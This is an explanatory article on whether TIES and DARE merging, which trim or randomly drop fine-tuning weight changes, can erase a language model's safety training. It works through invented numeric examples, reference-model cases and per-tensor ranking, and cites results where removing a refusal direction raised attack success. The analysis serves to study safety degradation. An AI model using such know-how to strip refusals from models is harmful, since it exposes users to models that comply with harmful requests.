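# Does trimming small weight changes in TIES and DARE merging remove a model's safety training?

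## What do TIES and DARE do to a model's weights?

TIES and DARE are methods for merging language models, which means combining the weights of several trained models into one model without further training. Both discard most of the changes that training made to each model's weights, then combine what is left. TIES (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023, *TIES-Merging*) discards the smallest changes. DARE (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models are Super Mario*) discards changes at random and enlarges the rest. Both groups found that models kept their skills even after most of the changes were discarded. Whether models also keep their safety training is a separate question, and the answer depends on what each method does to individual weights.

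### Fine-tuning, safety training and task vectors

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set them in stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives the model its general command of language, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked mathematics problems or instructions with good answers. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A developer might show it thousands of such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. This usually changes the model's existing weights rather than adding a separate safety component, so what the model learns about refusing is stored in the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic.

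A task vector records what fine-tuning changed. To compute one, take the weights of the fine-tuned model and subtract, weight by weight, those of a reference model, normally the pre-trained model from which the fine-tuning started:

τ = θ_ft − θ_ref

A task vector has one entry per weight, so a model with seven billion weights has a task vector with seven billion entries, most of them tiny. Yu and colleagues, who call these entries "delta parameters", found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002. In a safety-trained model, some of the entries make up the safety update, the part of the task vector that makes the model refuse. Nothing marks these entries as safety-related, and neither TIES nor DARE includes a step to identify them.

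Ilharco and colleagues proposed Task Arithmetic, the simplest way of merging with task vectors. It adds up the task vectors of all the models, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor λ, and adds the result to the reference model (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*).

θ_merged = θ_ref + λ · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Task Arithmetic doesn't delete any weight changes, so it is the natural control for TIES and DARE. If a TIES merge loses a skill that a Task Arithmetic merge of the same models keeps, the extra steps in TIES are the first possible causes to check.

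Adding task vectors can combine the skills of several models because the models share a starting point, according to Song and Zheng's (2026) survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to stay in one region of weight space where the training error is low, so a point between two of them usually still works. The models must also share an architecture so that their weights line up. Song and Zheng also describe how practitioners weaken toxic output by subtracting a task vector that encodes it, and warn that too strong a subtraction damages general ability.

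### TIES: trim, elect a sign, average

Adding up all the changes creates a problem that Yadav and colleagues call interference. Suppose one weight matters a great deal to a mathematics model, but fine-tuning barely moved that weight in four other models. Averaging the five changes leaves about a fifth of the mathematics model's change. If two skills require opposite changes to the same weight, the changes partly cancel and both skills may suffer. TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", addresses both problems by deleting some of the changes.

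TIES **trims** each task vector separately. It ranks the entries by absolute value, keeps the top k% and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps is called the density. A zero in the task vector means no change from the reference model, so at a density of 20%, 80% of the weights in each fine-tuned model return to exactly the values they had before fine-tuning.

**Elect.** For each weight, TIES then adds up the trimmed entries (written τ̂) across all the models and takes the sign of the total:

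γ = sgn(τ̂₁ + τ̂₂ + … + τ̂ₙ)

Song and Zheng describe this step as majority voting, which is a little misleading because the formula adds up the signed values of the changes instead of counting how many models have each sign. An entry of +0.9 in one model outweighs entries of −0.3 in two others, so large changes tend to prevail over small ones when the signs conflict.

**Merge.** For each weight, TIES averages only the entries whose sign agrees with the elected one. If A is the set of agreeing models and |A| their number, then

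τ_merged = (1/|A|) · Σ τ̂ₜ, summed over the models t in A

Entries with the losing sign drop out, and so do the zeros that trimming left behind. The average does not count them at all. An entry that only one model out of eight kept therefore enters the merge at full size, where plain averaging would have cut it to an eighth. Finally, TIES scales the merged vector and adds it back:

θ_merged = θ_ref + λ · τ_merged

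The scaling factor λ has a different effect in TIES than in Task Arithmetic because TIES averages the models' weight changes, while Task Arithmetic adds them. With n models, λ = 1 in TIES is roughly comparable to λ = 1/n in Task Arithmetic.

An invented example shows the difference. Two models have five weights each, and TIES keeps the two largest entries of each task vector, a density of 40%. The numbers are weight changes in thousandths.

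| Weight | Mathematics model | Coding model | Task Arithmetic (λ = 0.5) | TIES (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.05 | −0.1 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.2 | +0.02 | −0.09 | 0 |

Weight 3, where the two models' changes agree, comes out the same either way. On weight 1, the coding model's change loses the sign election, and the mathematics model's change is applied in full. Weights 2, 4 and 5 return to their values in the reference model, which removes any effect those small changes had in either model.

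Yadav and colleagues recommend a density of 20% and λ = 1 for people who have no test data for tuning the settings. They chose these defaults after trying densities of 10, 20 and 30% with values of λ from 0.8 to 3.0. A density of 20% worked best, and λ values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 did equally well. The search used small adapters, which take less compute to train than the whole model. The same settings gave mixed results on fully fine-tuned models. They beat Task Arithmetic on the language model T5-large and on two image models, but scored more than three points below it on the smaller T5-base.

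### DARE: drop at random, rescale, then merge

DARE stands for "drop and rescale", and it pays no attention to the size of a change. For every entry in a task vector, it draws a random number and sets the entry to zero with probability p, the drop rate. It then multiplies each surviving entry by 1/(1 − p):

m ~ Bernoulli(p)

τ̂ = (1 − m) · τ / (1 − p)

Here m is 1 for an entry that DARE drops and 0 for one that it keeps. The density is 1 − p, where p is the drop rate. At a drop rate of 90%, a change of 0.001 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 0.01, so its average over many draws is still 0.001.

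Yu and colleagues justify DARE's rescaling by showing that it preserves the expected output of a linear layer, the kind of operation that takes up most of a language model. Each output of such a layer is a weighted sum of the inputs. Call the part of that output that comes from fine-tuning Δh. If DARE drops each weight change with probability p and multiplies the rest by γ, the expected contribution becomes (1 − p) · γ · Δh. Choosing γ = 1/(1 − p) makes it Δh again. The result of a single random draw can still differ noticeably from this expected value, especially at high drop rates.

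Rescaling makes a large difference in practice. Yu and colleagues compared the internal activations of WizardMath-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, before and after DARE deleted some of its weight changes. With rescaling, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 even when DARE deleted 90% of the changes. Without rescaling, it fell to about 0.85 when DARE deleted 50% and 0.68 when it deleted 90%.

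DARE prepares each task vector for merging, and another method combines them. Task Arithmetic does this by adding the thinned and rescaled vectors to the reference model. The other common pairing is DARE-TIES, which uses TIES to elect signs and average the thinned vectors. Yadav, Vu and colleagues chose DARE-TIES to represent DARE in their experiments because it was the popular variant.

The effect of trimming in DARE-TIES depends on the settings, because trimming removes the smallest entries first, and those are the ones DARE has set to zero. At a drop rate of 90%, only a tenth of the entries survive, so trimming to a density of 20% removes only zeros. At a drop rate of 50%, the same trimming would also remove the smallest three fifths of the surviving entries. Yu and colleagues use the first case to explain why TIES gained more than Task Arithmetic from DARE in their merges. Random dropping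 had already removed so many changes that trimming by size deleted none of the remaining ones.

### Why deletion looked harmless

To support trimming, Yadav and colleagues first tested it on single models, before any merging. They used eleven versions of T0-3B, a language model with three billion weights, each fine-tuned for one task. The tasks were sentence completion, judging whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. For each version, they kept only the largest entries of the task vector and measured average performance. Keeping the top 20% gave results comparable to keeping all of them.

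A second experiment, which reversed the direction of some entries instead of deleting them, supported the first. Reversing more of the largest 20 or 30% of entries steadily lowered performance, while reversing entries in the smallest 80 or 70% had little effect. This is rather strong evidence that the small entries were mostly noise for these tasks.

Two features of the set-up limit how far this finding generalizes. First, the eleven models were fine-tuned through (IA)³ adapters, which are short learned vectors that scale a model's internal activations while its own weights stay fixed. Trimming an adapter changes far fewer numbers than trimming billions of ordinary weights. Second, Yadav and colleagues had each model rank a fixed set of possible answers and counted it right if the correct one came first, so the models never had to write a reply, which is where a refusal would appear. They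 also caution that the effect of density on a merge might change with the distribution of values in the task vector.

Trimming also did not account for most of the gain from TIES. In tests that removed one step at a time, leaving out trimming lowered the score by 1.5 points on fully fine-tuned T5-base models (from 74.5 to 73.0) and by 0.1 on the adapters. Leaving out the average over agreeing entries lowered the score more in both cases.

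Yu and colleagues tested dropping weight changes from fully fine-tuned language models, at rates from zero to 90% in steps of ten percentage points, and then at 99%. The models had between 7 and 70 billion weights and were fine-tuned for mathematics, coding or instruction following. Yu and colleagues also tested two older and much smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, on eight language-understanding tasks. In most cases, dropping 90% of the changes reduced performance only slightly. At 99%, the largest mathematics model, WizardMath-70B, still performed well, but the 7B and 13B versions failed. They concluded that the changes made by fine-tuning are extremely redundant and that more of them can be dropped from larger models.

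WizardLM-70B, a general instruction-following model, was one exception. Its performance fell sharply when DARE dropped 90% of its weight changes, although the performance of mathematics and coding models of similar or smaller size did not. Yu and colleagues suggest that following instructions is a harder and more general ability, which needs more of the changes and makes them depend on one another, but they did not test this. If they are right, trimming might also weaken safety training, because refusing harmful requests across every subject seems more like a general habit of response than like skill at school mathematics. That is an inference, as their experiment did not measure refusal.

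DARE also works only when the weight changes are small. Yu and colleagues showed this with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a coding model built on Code Llama, which is Llama 2 after extensive further training on code. When they subtracted Llama 2 instead of Code Llama to get the task vector, many entries exceeded 0.01, and dropping just 10% of the entries reduced the score on a coding test from 63.41 to zero.

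The DARE paper also reports the result that counts most against trimming. Yu and colleagues compared random dropping with deleting the smallest changes, as TIES does in its trim step. Random dropping with rescaling did better in most cases, and its lead grew with the drop rate. They argued that deletion by magnitude neglects what the small changes contribute. Adding rescaling to deletion by magnitude did not help. At a drop rate of 70%, it lowered a 7B model's score on grade-school mathematics from 46.70 to 0.37. The two papers therefore disagree somewhat about small changes, which looked like noise in the eleven adapter tasks but appear to contribute jointly to performance in larger language models.

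Yu and colleagues merged WizardLM-13B with a coding model. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, the two models had scored 36.59 and 23.78 separately. Merging them with Task Arithmetic gave a model that scored 31.70, but merging them with TIES gave one that scored zero, losing a skill both original models had. DARE-TIES brought the score back up to 18.29. The loss shouldn't be attributed to trimming alone, because TIES also elects signs, and the densities they tried in these merges, 50% and above, trim far less than the default. With other combinations of models, TIES matched or beat Task Arithmetic on the same test.

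### What the tests measured, and what they left out

None of the main experiments in the two papers measured refusal. They covered classification and multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems, short programs and, in the DARE paper, instruction following, which AlpacaEval scores by how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. The closest test to a safety test was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It is one of six parts of a public leaderboard on which Yu and colleagues entered two merged models. The better one, made at a drop rate of 50%, scored 71.22 on TruthfulQA, slightly below the 72.37 of one of its source models. This score doesn't measure refusal, because a model can be truthful and still give accurate instructions for making a weapon.

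TIES and DARE were designed to combine several skills in one model, so both papers measured skills. Yadav and colleagues did the same in a later study of merging at scale. They ran 384 merging experiments on versions of Google's PaLM 2 with up to 64 billion weights, using tasks that included question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Plain averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES performed much alike on the largest instruction-tuned models. By these scores, it makes little difference at that scale whether a method deletes weight changes. But the scores would not show whether one of the methods had also made the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

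By 2024, Yu and colleagues could cite hundreds of models made with DARE on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, and several popular software packages that included the method. Song and Zheng write in 2026 that merging has gone from a niche technique to a mainstream part of language-model development. They credit TIES and DARE, among other methods, with that change, and MergeKit, a free toolkit, with making them usable by people without specialist knowledge. A hobbyist can now merge a safety-trained chat model with a mathematics model on an ordinary computer and publish the result without testing how it responds to harmful requests.

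Song and Zheng also note that a change with a small absolute value may still encode something critical for a task. TIES would delete such a change because it is small. The hypothesis for TIES is therefore that if safety training changes a model's weights only slightly, trimming removes it. DARE drops changes at random, so it would delete a small change no more often than a large one. Random dropping should threaten safety training mainly if refusal depends on many changes working together, which is close to what Yu and colleagues suspected of instruction following.

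## When does trimming reach the safety update at all?

Trimming can delete a safety update only if the task vector contains one. That depends on which base model is subtracted to compute the vector. Arcee AI's *mergekit* repository lists a base model as a required input for TIES and DARE and leaves the choice to the user.

Safety training can enter a merge in three ways. In case A, the reference model has already had safety training, and the merge adds skills to it. In case B, the reference model has only been pre-trained, and one of the models merged into it is a safety-trained chat model. In case C, the merge combines the skill vectors with a safety vector, which is a task vector obtained by training only for safety.

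### Case A: the reference model is already safety-trained

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, set up their tests this way. They started from chat models that already refuse many harmful requests, subtracted each from a specialist version of the same model, and added the processed difference back:

θ_merged = θ_aligned + Σ λᵢ · f(τᵢ)

Here f is whatever the merging method does to a task vector before adding it. The safety update is part of θ_aligned, which f does not change. When TIES trims an entry, that weight keeps its value from the aligned model. If TIES trimmed every entry, the result would be the aligned model.

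Trimming might even protect safety here. Ma and colleagues note from earlier work that fine-tuning an aligned model can weaken its refusals even when the training examples are harmless. A mathematics vector may therefore carry some damage to safety, and trimming deletes whatever part of that damage lies in small entries. One of their two vectors came from an "uncensored" model whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals. If refusal depends on many small changes, undoing it might also take many small changes, which trimming would delete. In practice the choice of method mattered little, with attack success rates (the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with) differing by at most 3.5 percentage points between the four methods, which included Task Arithmetic and TIES.

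Case A doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, though. If two fine-tuning changes offset each other's effect on refusal, deleting the smaller one leaves the larger one unopposed. The aligned model may also comply with many harmful requests even before merging. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with 48% of harmful requests before merging, compared with 20% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

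A common-sense mistake produces an odd variant of case A. Suppose someone fine-tuned a mathematics model M directly from the raw pre-trained model P, and a hobbyist merges it into a chat model C using C as the reference. The task vector is then

M − C = (M − P) − (C − P)

The second bracket is everything that chat training changed, including the safety update, and it is subtracted. Adding the full vector to C gives M, which never had any safety training. Trimming the vector first leaves some weights at C's values. If the safety changes are small, TIES would therefore preserve more of them than Task Arithmetic at the same scale, so trimming would be the safer option here.

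Where a trimmed weight ends up depends on which model the changes are added to. Most recipes add them back to the same model that they subtracted, but some do not. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) subtracted the language model Mistral from LLaVA-Mistral, a version of it that also handles images. They deleted the smallest entries of the difference and added a scaled copy of the rest to LLaVA-Mistral. A weight whose entry they deleted therefore kept its LLaVA-Mistral value and did not go back to Mistral's. They measured reasoning and vision, not safety.

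### Case B: a raw reference and a chat model among the sources

Subtracting a raw pre-trained model's weights from a chat model's gives a vector that holds everything the developer taught after pre-training, including following instructions, keeping to a format, adopting a tone and refusing harmful requests. TIES ranks all of these weight changes together by size. Weights whose changes fall below the cut-off return to the values they had before the model learned to refuse anything. This is the clearest case in which trimming could remove safety training, as the hypothesis predicts.

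People do merge with raw references. A recipe in the Hugging Face discussion *What is the density for TIES when using DARE* merges fine-tuned models with DARE-TIES at a density of 0.53, using the pre-trained Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the base model. The person who opened the discussion asked how much the TIES stage trims after DARE has dropped entries. Someone replied that TIES probably uses the same density, but that they hadn't checked. If that guess is right, trimming removed almost nothing more, because DARE had already set about 47% of the entries to zero. So a recipe that names TIES may involve hardly any trimming by size, and its users may not know.

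The same two models can fall under case A or case B, depending on the reference. Take a mathematics model M that someone fine-tuned from the chat model C. With C as the reference, the merge is case A and the safety update is out of reach. With the raw model P as the reference, the mathematics vector becomes

M − P = (M − C) + (C − P)

and now includes the chat model's safety update as well. If the hobbyist also merges C itself, two of the vectors carry that update. This gives it some protection, because a safety change that survives in just one of the two vectors still enters the merge at full size, provided that it wins the sign election. It disappears at the trimming stage only if it falls below the cut-off in both.

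### Case C: a separate safety vector

A safety vector can come from training a model only on refusals, or from subtracting an unsafe model from an aligned one. Ma and colleagues subtract a version of the aligned model with its refusals removed. They mention that training a copy to comply with harmful requests could also produce the unsafe model. They use the vector to locate safety in the weights and don't merge it, but they cite work by others that merges alignment and domain vectors.

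Trimming does reach the safety update in case C, but it compares the safety changes only with one another. At a density of 20%, TIES keeps the largest fifth of the safety vector, however large the mathematics vector is. The effect on safety depends on whether that fifth is enough to make the model refuse. Yadav and colleagues asked essentially the same question about skills when they trimmed single models.

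### Small vectors and small entries

It is tempting to reason that safety training changes a model less than mathematics training does, so trimming by size must hit safety harder. That does not follow, because TIES ranks the entries of each task vector separately. Multiplying a whole vector by 0.1 makes every entry ten times smaller and leaves their order exactly as it was. In symbols, for any positive number c,

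trim(c · τ) = c · trim(τ)

Trimming removes the same share of entries from a safety vector as from a skill vector ten times as long. It also removes the same entries it would if the safety vector were scaled up to that length. Overall length first matters in the next step, the sign election, which weighs entries from different models against each other.

Trimming therefore singles out safety only if safety depends on the small entries of its own vector. In case B, the safety changes must be smaller than the chat model's other changes. In case C, the changes that matter most for refusal must be among the smaller ones in the safety vector.

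Trimming could delete the entire safety update, as an example with invented numbers shows. A chat model's task vector has ten entries. Two of them, 0.9 and 0.8, make the model follow instructions. The other eight are 0.2 each, and together they make it refuse harmful requests. If the strength of refusal is their sum, it starts at 1.6. At a density of 20%, TIES keeps the 0.9 and the 0.8 and deletes the other eight, so the strength of refusal falls to zero.

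Squared length, the sum of the squared entries, is a common measure of how much of a vector is left. The two large entries contribute 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45 and the eight small ones 8 × 0.04 = 0.32, for a total of 1.77. Trimming the small entries removes only about 18% of the squared length, but it reduces the strength of refusal from 1.6 to zero. A test of instruction following would not show the loss. Multiplying all ten entries by 0.1 would leave these proportions unchanged.

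The same eight safety changes fare very differently in the three cases:

| Case | Where the eight safety changes are | What TIES trims | Safety changes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In the reference model | A skill vector | 8 of 8 |
| B | In the chat model's vector, beside the 0.9 and the 0.8 | The chat model's vector | 0 of 8 |
| C | In a safety vector whose other two entries are zero | The safety vector | 2 of 8 |

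The row for case A assumes the skill vector does not change those eight weights. In case C, two safety changes survive because no larger changes compete with them, so a quarter of the effect remains.

The result of this example depends on the numbers chosen for it. If refusal were in the two large entries instead, trimming would keep all of the safety update and delete the instruction following. Whether real safety updates look like the eight small entries has to be measured. A real model can, however, lose refusals and keep its skills. When Ma and colleagues removed a single direction associated with refusal from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 20% to 64%, while its score fell only from 0.80 to 0.79 on grade-school mathematics and from 0.74 to 0.73 on a general-knowledge test. But they chose that direction because it controls refusal, whereas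 trimming selects entries only by size.

How much a merge trims also depends on the density, and tuning for accuracy can push the density to either extreme. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that TIES merges were most accurate at very low or very high densities and clearly worse in between. Near 100%, TIES trims next to nothing and behaves almost like Task Arithmetic. The study used 10% for its main evaluation to test TIES with trimming in effect. In the ten-entry example, a density of 10% would leave only the 0.9.

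### Ranking over the whole model or within each tensor

Keeping "the largest 20%" of a task vector can mean ranking all its entries together, or ranking each tensor separately and keeping the largest 20% of each. A tensor is a block of the model's weights, typically the matrix for one operation in one layer.

Yadav and colleagues describe a single ranking over the task vector. The TIES implementation in FusionBench, a library of merging methods, matches that description because it joins all of a model's weights into one long vector before trimming. FusionBench is a separate project, so this is only indirect evidence about the code behind the original experiments. Its implementation also adds up the merged entries by default, whereas the paper averages them.

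PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training and merging small adapters, appears to trim each tensor separately. Hugging Face's *Model merge* documentation describes a pruning function that takes one tensor and a density. The code multiplies the density by the number of entries in the tensor and keeps that many of the largest. Every tensor therefore keeps the same share of its entries, unless another part of the program joins the tensors first. A LoRA adapter stores the change to a large weight matrix as two much smaller matrices, which the model multiplies together. If the software trims these smaller matrices, deleting one entry alters a whole row or column of changes instead of returning a single weight to its reference value.

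MergeKit probably also ranks weight changes within each tensor, although the evidence is circumstantial. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) explain in *Arcee's MergeKit* that the toolkit loads only the tensors it needs for each operation, which lets it run on a laptop. Ranking billions of entries together would fit badly with that design, because the program would first have to go through the whole model to find the cut-off. Code for a different merging method, which builds on MergeKit and carries a copyright notice from Arcee AI (2025), computes each threshold from a single tensor.

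The choice between ranking entries across the whole model and ranking them within each tensor matters if safety is concentrated in a few layers. Suppose a task vector has ten tensors of 100 entries each, and the safety changes are the 100 entries of one tensor. Trimming to a density of 20% keeps 200 entries. A whole-model ranking deletes all 100 safety changes if at least 200 entries elsewhere are larger than any of them, and keeps all 100 if they are the largest in the model. A per-tensor ranking keeps 20 of them in both cases.

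Research on pruning, which deletes the weights themselves to make a network smaller, has run into the same issue. *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) points out that ranking weights across a whole network doesn't guarantee that every layer keeps at least one. *A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network Pruning* (2021) assumes that small weights fall into layers at random, so every layer loses roughly the same number, and ranking across the network gives much the same result as ranking within each layer. That assumption may be fair for an ordinary network, but a safety update concentrated in a few layers could easily break it.

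If safety training changed one layer only a tenth as much as other layers, a whole-model ranking could delete that layer's changes entirely. A per-tensor ranking would keep the same entries it would have kept if that layer's changes were ten times larger. With per-tensor software, trimming would therefore remove safety training only if safety changes are small compared with other changes in the same tensor.

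Some newer methods vary the density across the model. *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025) prunes layer by layer, on the grounds that layers contribute differently to a merge. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2025) sets a separate density for each tensor and trims most where there are a few large changes and many small ones. The ten-entry example has that pattern, so if safety updates resemble it, this rule would trim them more than a uniform density would. MergeKit also lets users set parameters for tensors by name, according to Arcee AI's documentation. Someone who knew which layers carried the safety update could keep every change there and trim only the others.

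## Are safety updates really the small ones?

The hypothesis about TIES assumes that safety training changes a model only slightly. This could mean that the safety update has a small total length, has small individual entries, changes few weights, or has low rank.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. In a rank-one update, every row is a multiple of the same row. Such an update to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes only 8,192 numbers to describe, yet it can change all 16.8 million weights.

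| Claim about the safety update | What trimming to a density of 20% does |
|---|---|
| Small total length | Deletes the same share as from a long vector |
| Small entries compared with the rest of the vector | Deletes these entries first |
| Few weights touched | Deletes no real changes if fewer than 20% of the entries are non-zero |
| Low rank | Depends on how the sizes of the entries vary |

Trimming puts an update directly at risk only if the update's individual entries are small. An update that changes few weights is well protected if its task vector contains no other updates. Low rank alone doesn't determine the risk. Trimming deletes most of a rank-one update spread evenly over its matrix, but does little harm to one concentrated in a few rows and columns.

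### How far does training move the weights?

The cleanest comparison of total update length is between two general training methods, not safety training specifically. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, so a developer can use it to teach refusal. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compared the two at the same learning rate. After 600 steps, supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights by about 0.6% of their length and DPO by about 0.3%. After 10,000 steps, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. DPO's update was shorter both times, but by a factor of at most about two.

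*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a much shorter update for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning. However, DPO used a tenth of the learning rate and about a fortieth of the examples, so the method may not explain the gap. DPO also scored highest on grade-school mathematics, at 93.5%, so length seems a poor guide to what an update achieves.

Length may also depend on the behaviour being trained. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) used DPO to train five behaviours and found that weights moved faster when the preferred and rejected answers were easier to tell apart. The experiments measured only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is very easy to tell apart from explaining it, so safety training might produce a fairly long update, but this is a guess.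 Safety vectors are not always the shorter ones, since in one merge the refusal vector was four to five times longer than the other vector.

### How many weights change?

Preference training and reinforcement learning often leave most weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) counted the unchanged weights in published models trained with these methods. The table converts some of these counts into the share of weights that changed, treating differences below 0.00000001 as no change. The last column is calculated from that share, assuming that all the model's weight changes are ranked together. KTO, SimPO and ORPO are preference training methods.

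| Model and method | Weights changed | Weights changed by more than 0.00001 | Share of the changes that trimming to 20% would delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 12.4% | 4.8% | None |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 24.0% | 18.6% | 17% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 28.2% | 4.0% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, SimPO | 40.6% | 10.9% | 51% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha, ORPO | 49.6% | 46.8% | 60% |

In every row but the last, all the deleted changes would be smaller than 0.00001. If refusals came from training like this, and the merge used the model from just before that training as its reference, trimming at the default density would probably do little damage.

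If the task vector is measured from the pre-trained model, it also includes the earlier supervised fine-tuning, which changes most weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning typically left between 0.6% and 18.8% of weights unchanged, compared with 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning. Trimming would then compare a sparse safety update's changes with the many made by fine-tuning, and any small safety changes would be among the first removed.

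But the individual changes in a short, sparse update aren't necessarily small. A vector's length is the typical size of its non-zero entries multiplied by the square root of their number, so an update half as long as another, on a quarter as many weights, has changes of the same typical size. Changes from supervised fine-tuning also vary widely in size. Yu and colleagues found that they were usually within 0.0002 in one coding model, compared with 0.002 in their other 13B models.

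Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning computes a change for nearly every weight, but bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before the stored number changes. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 25 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights where these steps can add up, but many of the accumulated changes stay too small to alter the bfloat16 value.

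Measurements on a 30-billion-weight model in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) fit this account. Few weights stayed the same between updates in a 32-bit format, many more did in bfloat16, and the most did in an 8-bit format. *The Path Not Taken* also criticises counts that use one fixed tolerance for all weights, because the smallest change that bfloat16 can store grows with the size of the weight. The exact percentages in the table above should therefore be read with some caution.

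Rounding could also distort trimming. The smallest change that bfloat16 can store is about 0.0005 for a weight of 0.1 and about 0.00006 for a weight of 0.01. If training moves both weights by one such step, the first change is about eight times larger, so TIES ranks it higher, although the difference reflects only the size of the weights. No experiment has tested how this affects refusals, but it is a reason to doubt that the smallest changes in a stored model are the ones that mattered least in training.

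One of these studies, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), measured actual safety training. It divided the length of the change in each tensor by the tensor's original length. The largest relative changes were in deeper layers and in the matrices that expand the signal inside the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one word at a time). The attention matrices, which move information between words, changed less. Ranking changes over the whole model might therefore delete more of the attention changes, while ranking within each tensor would not. The paper attributes the pattern to an extra component used in its training method, so other safety training may look different. It also doesn't compare safety training with skill training or rank individual entries.

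### Why do sparse updates merge badly in one study and not in another?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparsity Curse* that models trained by reinforcement learning are hard to merge, even though sparse updates survive trimming well. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. In their models trained this way, between 47% and 86% of the weights were unchanged, counting any difference under 0.00001 as no change. In most of the models from supervised fine-tuning, between 2% and 22% were unchanged, although one had 60%. The range can be even wider. In three agents examined by Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, training changed between 3.2% and 54.3% of the weights.

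Wu and colleagues merged two 7B mathematics models that averaged 76.30 on MATH, a test of competition problems. The merged model scored 54.28 with Task Arithmetic and 55.04 with TIES, both below the 71.48 of the model from which training started. When they merged two models from supervised fine-tuning, which averaged 58.53, every method produced a model that scored above 71. The contrast is less clear at 1.5B, where the merges of supervised models also scored below their parents' average on MATH.

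Trimming can't be the main cause of this failure, because Task Arithmetic deletes nothing and did about as badly as TIES. Conflicting signs don't fully explain it either. In a merge of a 1.5B mathematics model with a coding model, the two models' changes had opposite signs on only 1.92% of the weights, yet the HumanEval coding score fell from 36.58 to 16.46 with TIES and to 11.58 with Task Arithmetic.

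Wu and colleagues blame the directions of the updates. They compared pairs of models trained separately by reinforcement learning and found that their updates were almost orthogonal (cosine similarity close to zero). They suggest that each run finds its own shortcut to good answers, and that mixing two shortcuts may produce neither. They also projected the models' internal activations onto two dimensions. The merged supervised model's activations lay on a broad ridge between those of its parents, whereas the merged reinforcement-learning model's lay outside the narrow region where its parents' were concentrated. The projection leaves out about a third of the variation, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

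McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar geometry, but merging did not cause a collapse. He trained one version of Qwen3-8B on easy tasks and another on harder ones in AppWorld, where a model carries out tasks across simulated apps. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.0001 for random adapters of the same shape and about 0.8 for two checkpoints from the same run. The TIES merge completed 14.3% of the test tasks, compared with 12.5% and 13.7% for the separate models and 16.1% for a model trained on both sets of tasks. The differences were not statistically significant.

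Near-orthogonal updates therefore can't be enough to make a merge fail. McClendon cites the more common view that they should reduce interference, because each update changes the model little in the other's direction. Several other differences between the two studies could explain the results. McClendon trained both models with the same recipe for about ten rounds, on tasks from one benchmark, whereas Wu and colleagues merged finished models from different developers. McClendon also used rank-16 LoRA adapters, which changed mostly the same weights in both models, with about 65% overlap. His models show that an update can have very low rank and still be far from sparse.

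McClendon's test may also have been too coarse to detect damage. It had 168 tasks, about a third of which were too hard for any of the models, and he trained each model only once. On a finer score that gives credit for partly completed tasks, the TIES merge reached 0.446 and the jointly trained model 0.539, a significant difference. He warns against reading this as a loss of ability, since this score and the completion rate rank some of the models differently.

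Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) provide a third piece of evidence in *ISO*. A weight matrix can be split into a set of directions and a set of strengths, called singular values. They found that reinforcement learning changes the directions but barely changes the strengths. Merging the changes in direction scored best overall among the methods they tested that need no extra data. This would make sense if the problem came from combining updates weight by weight, as Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE all do.

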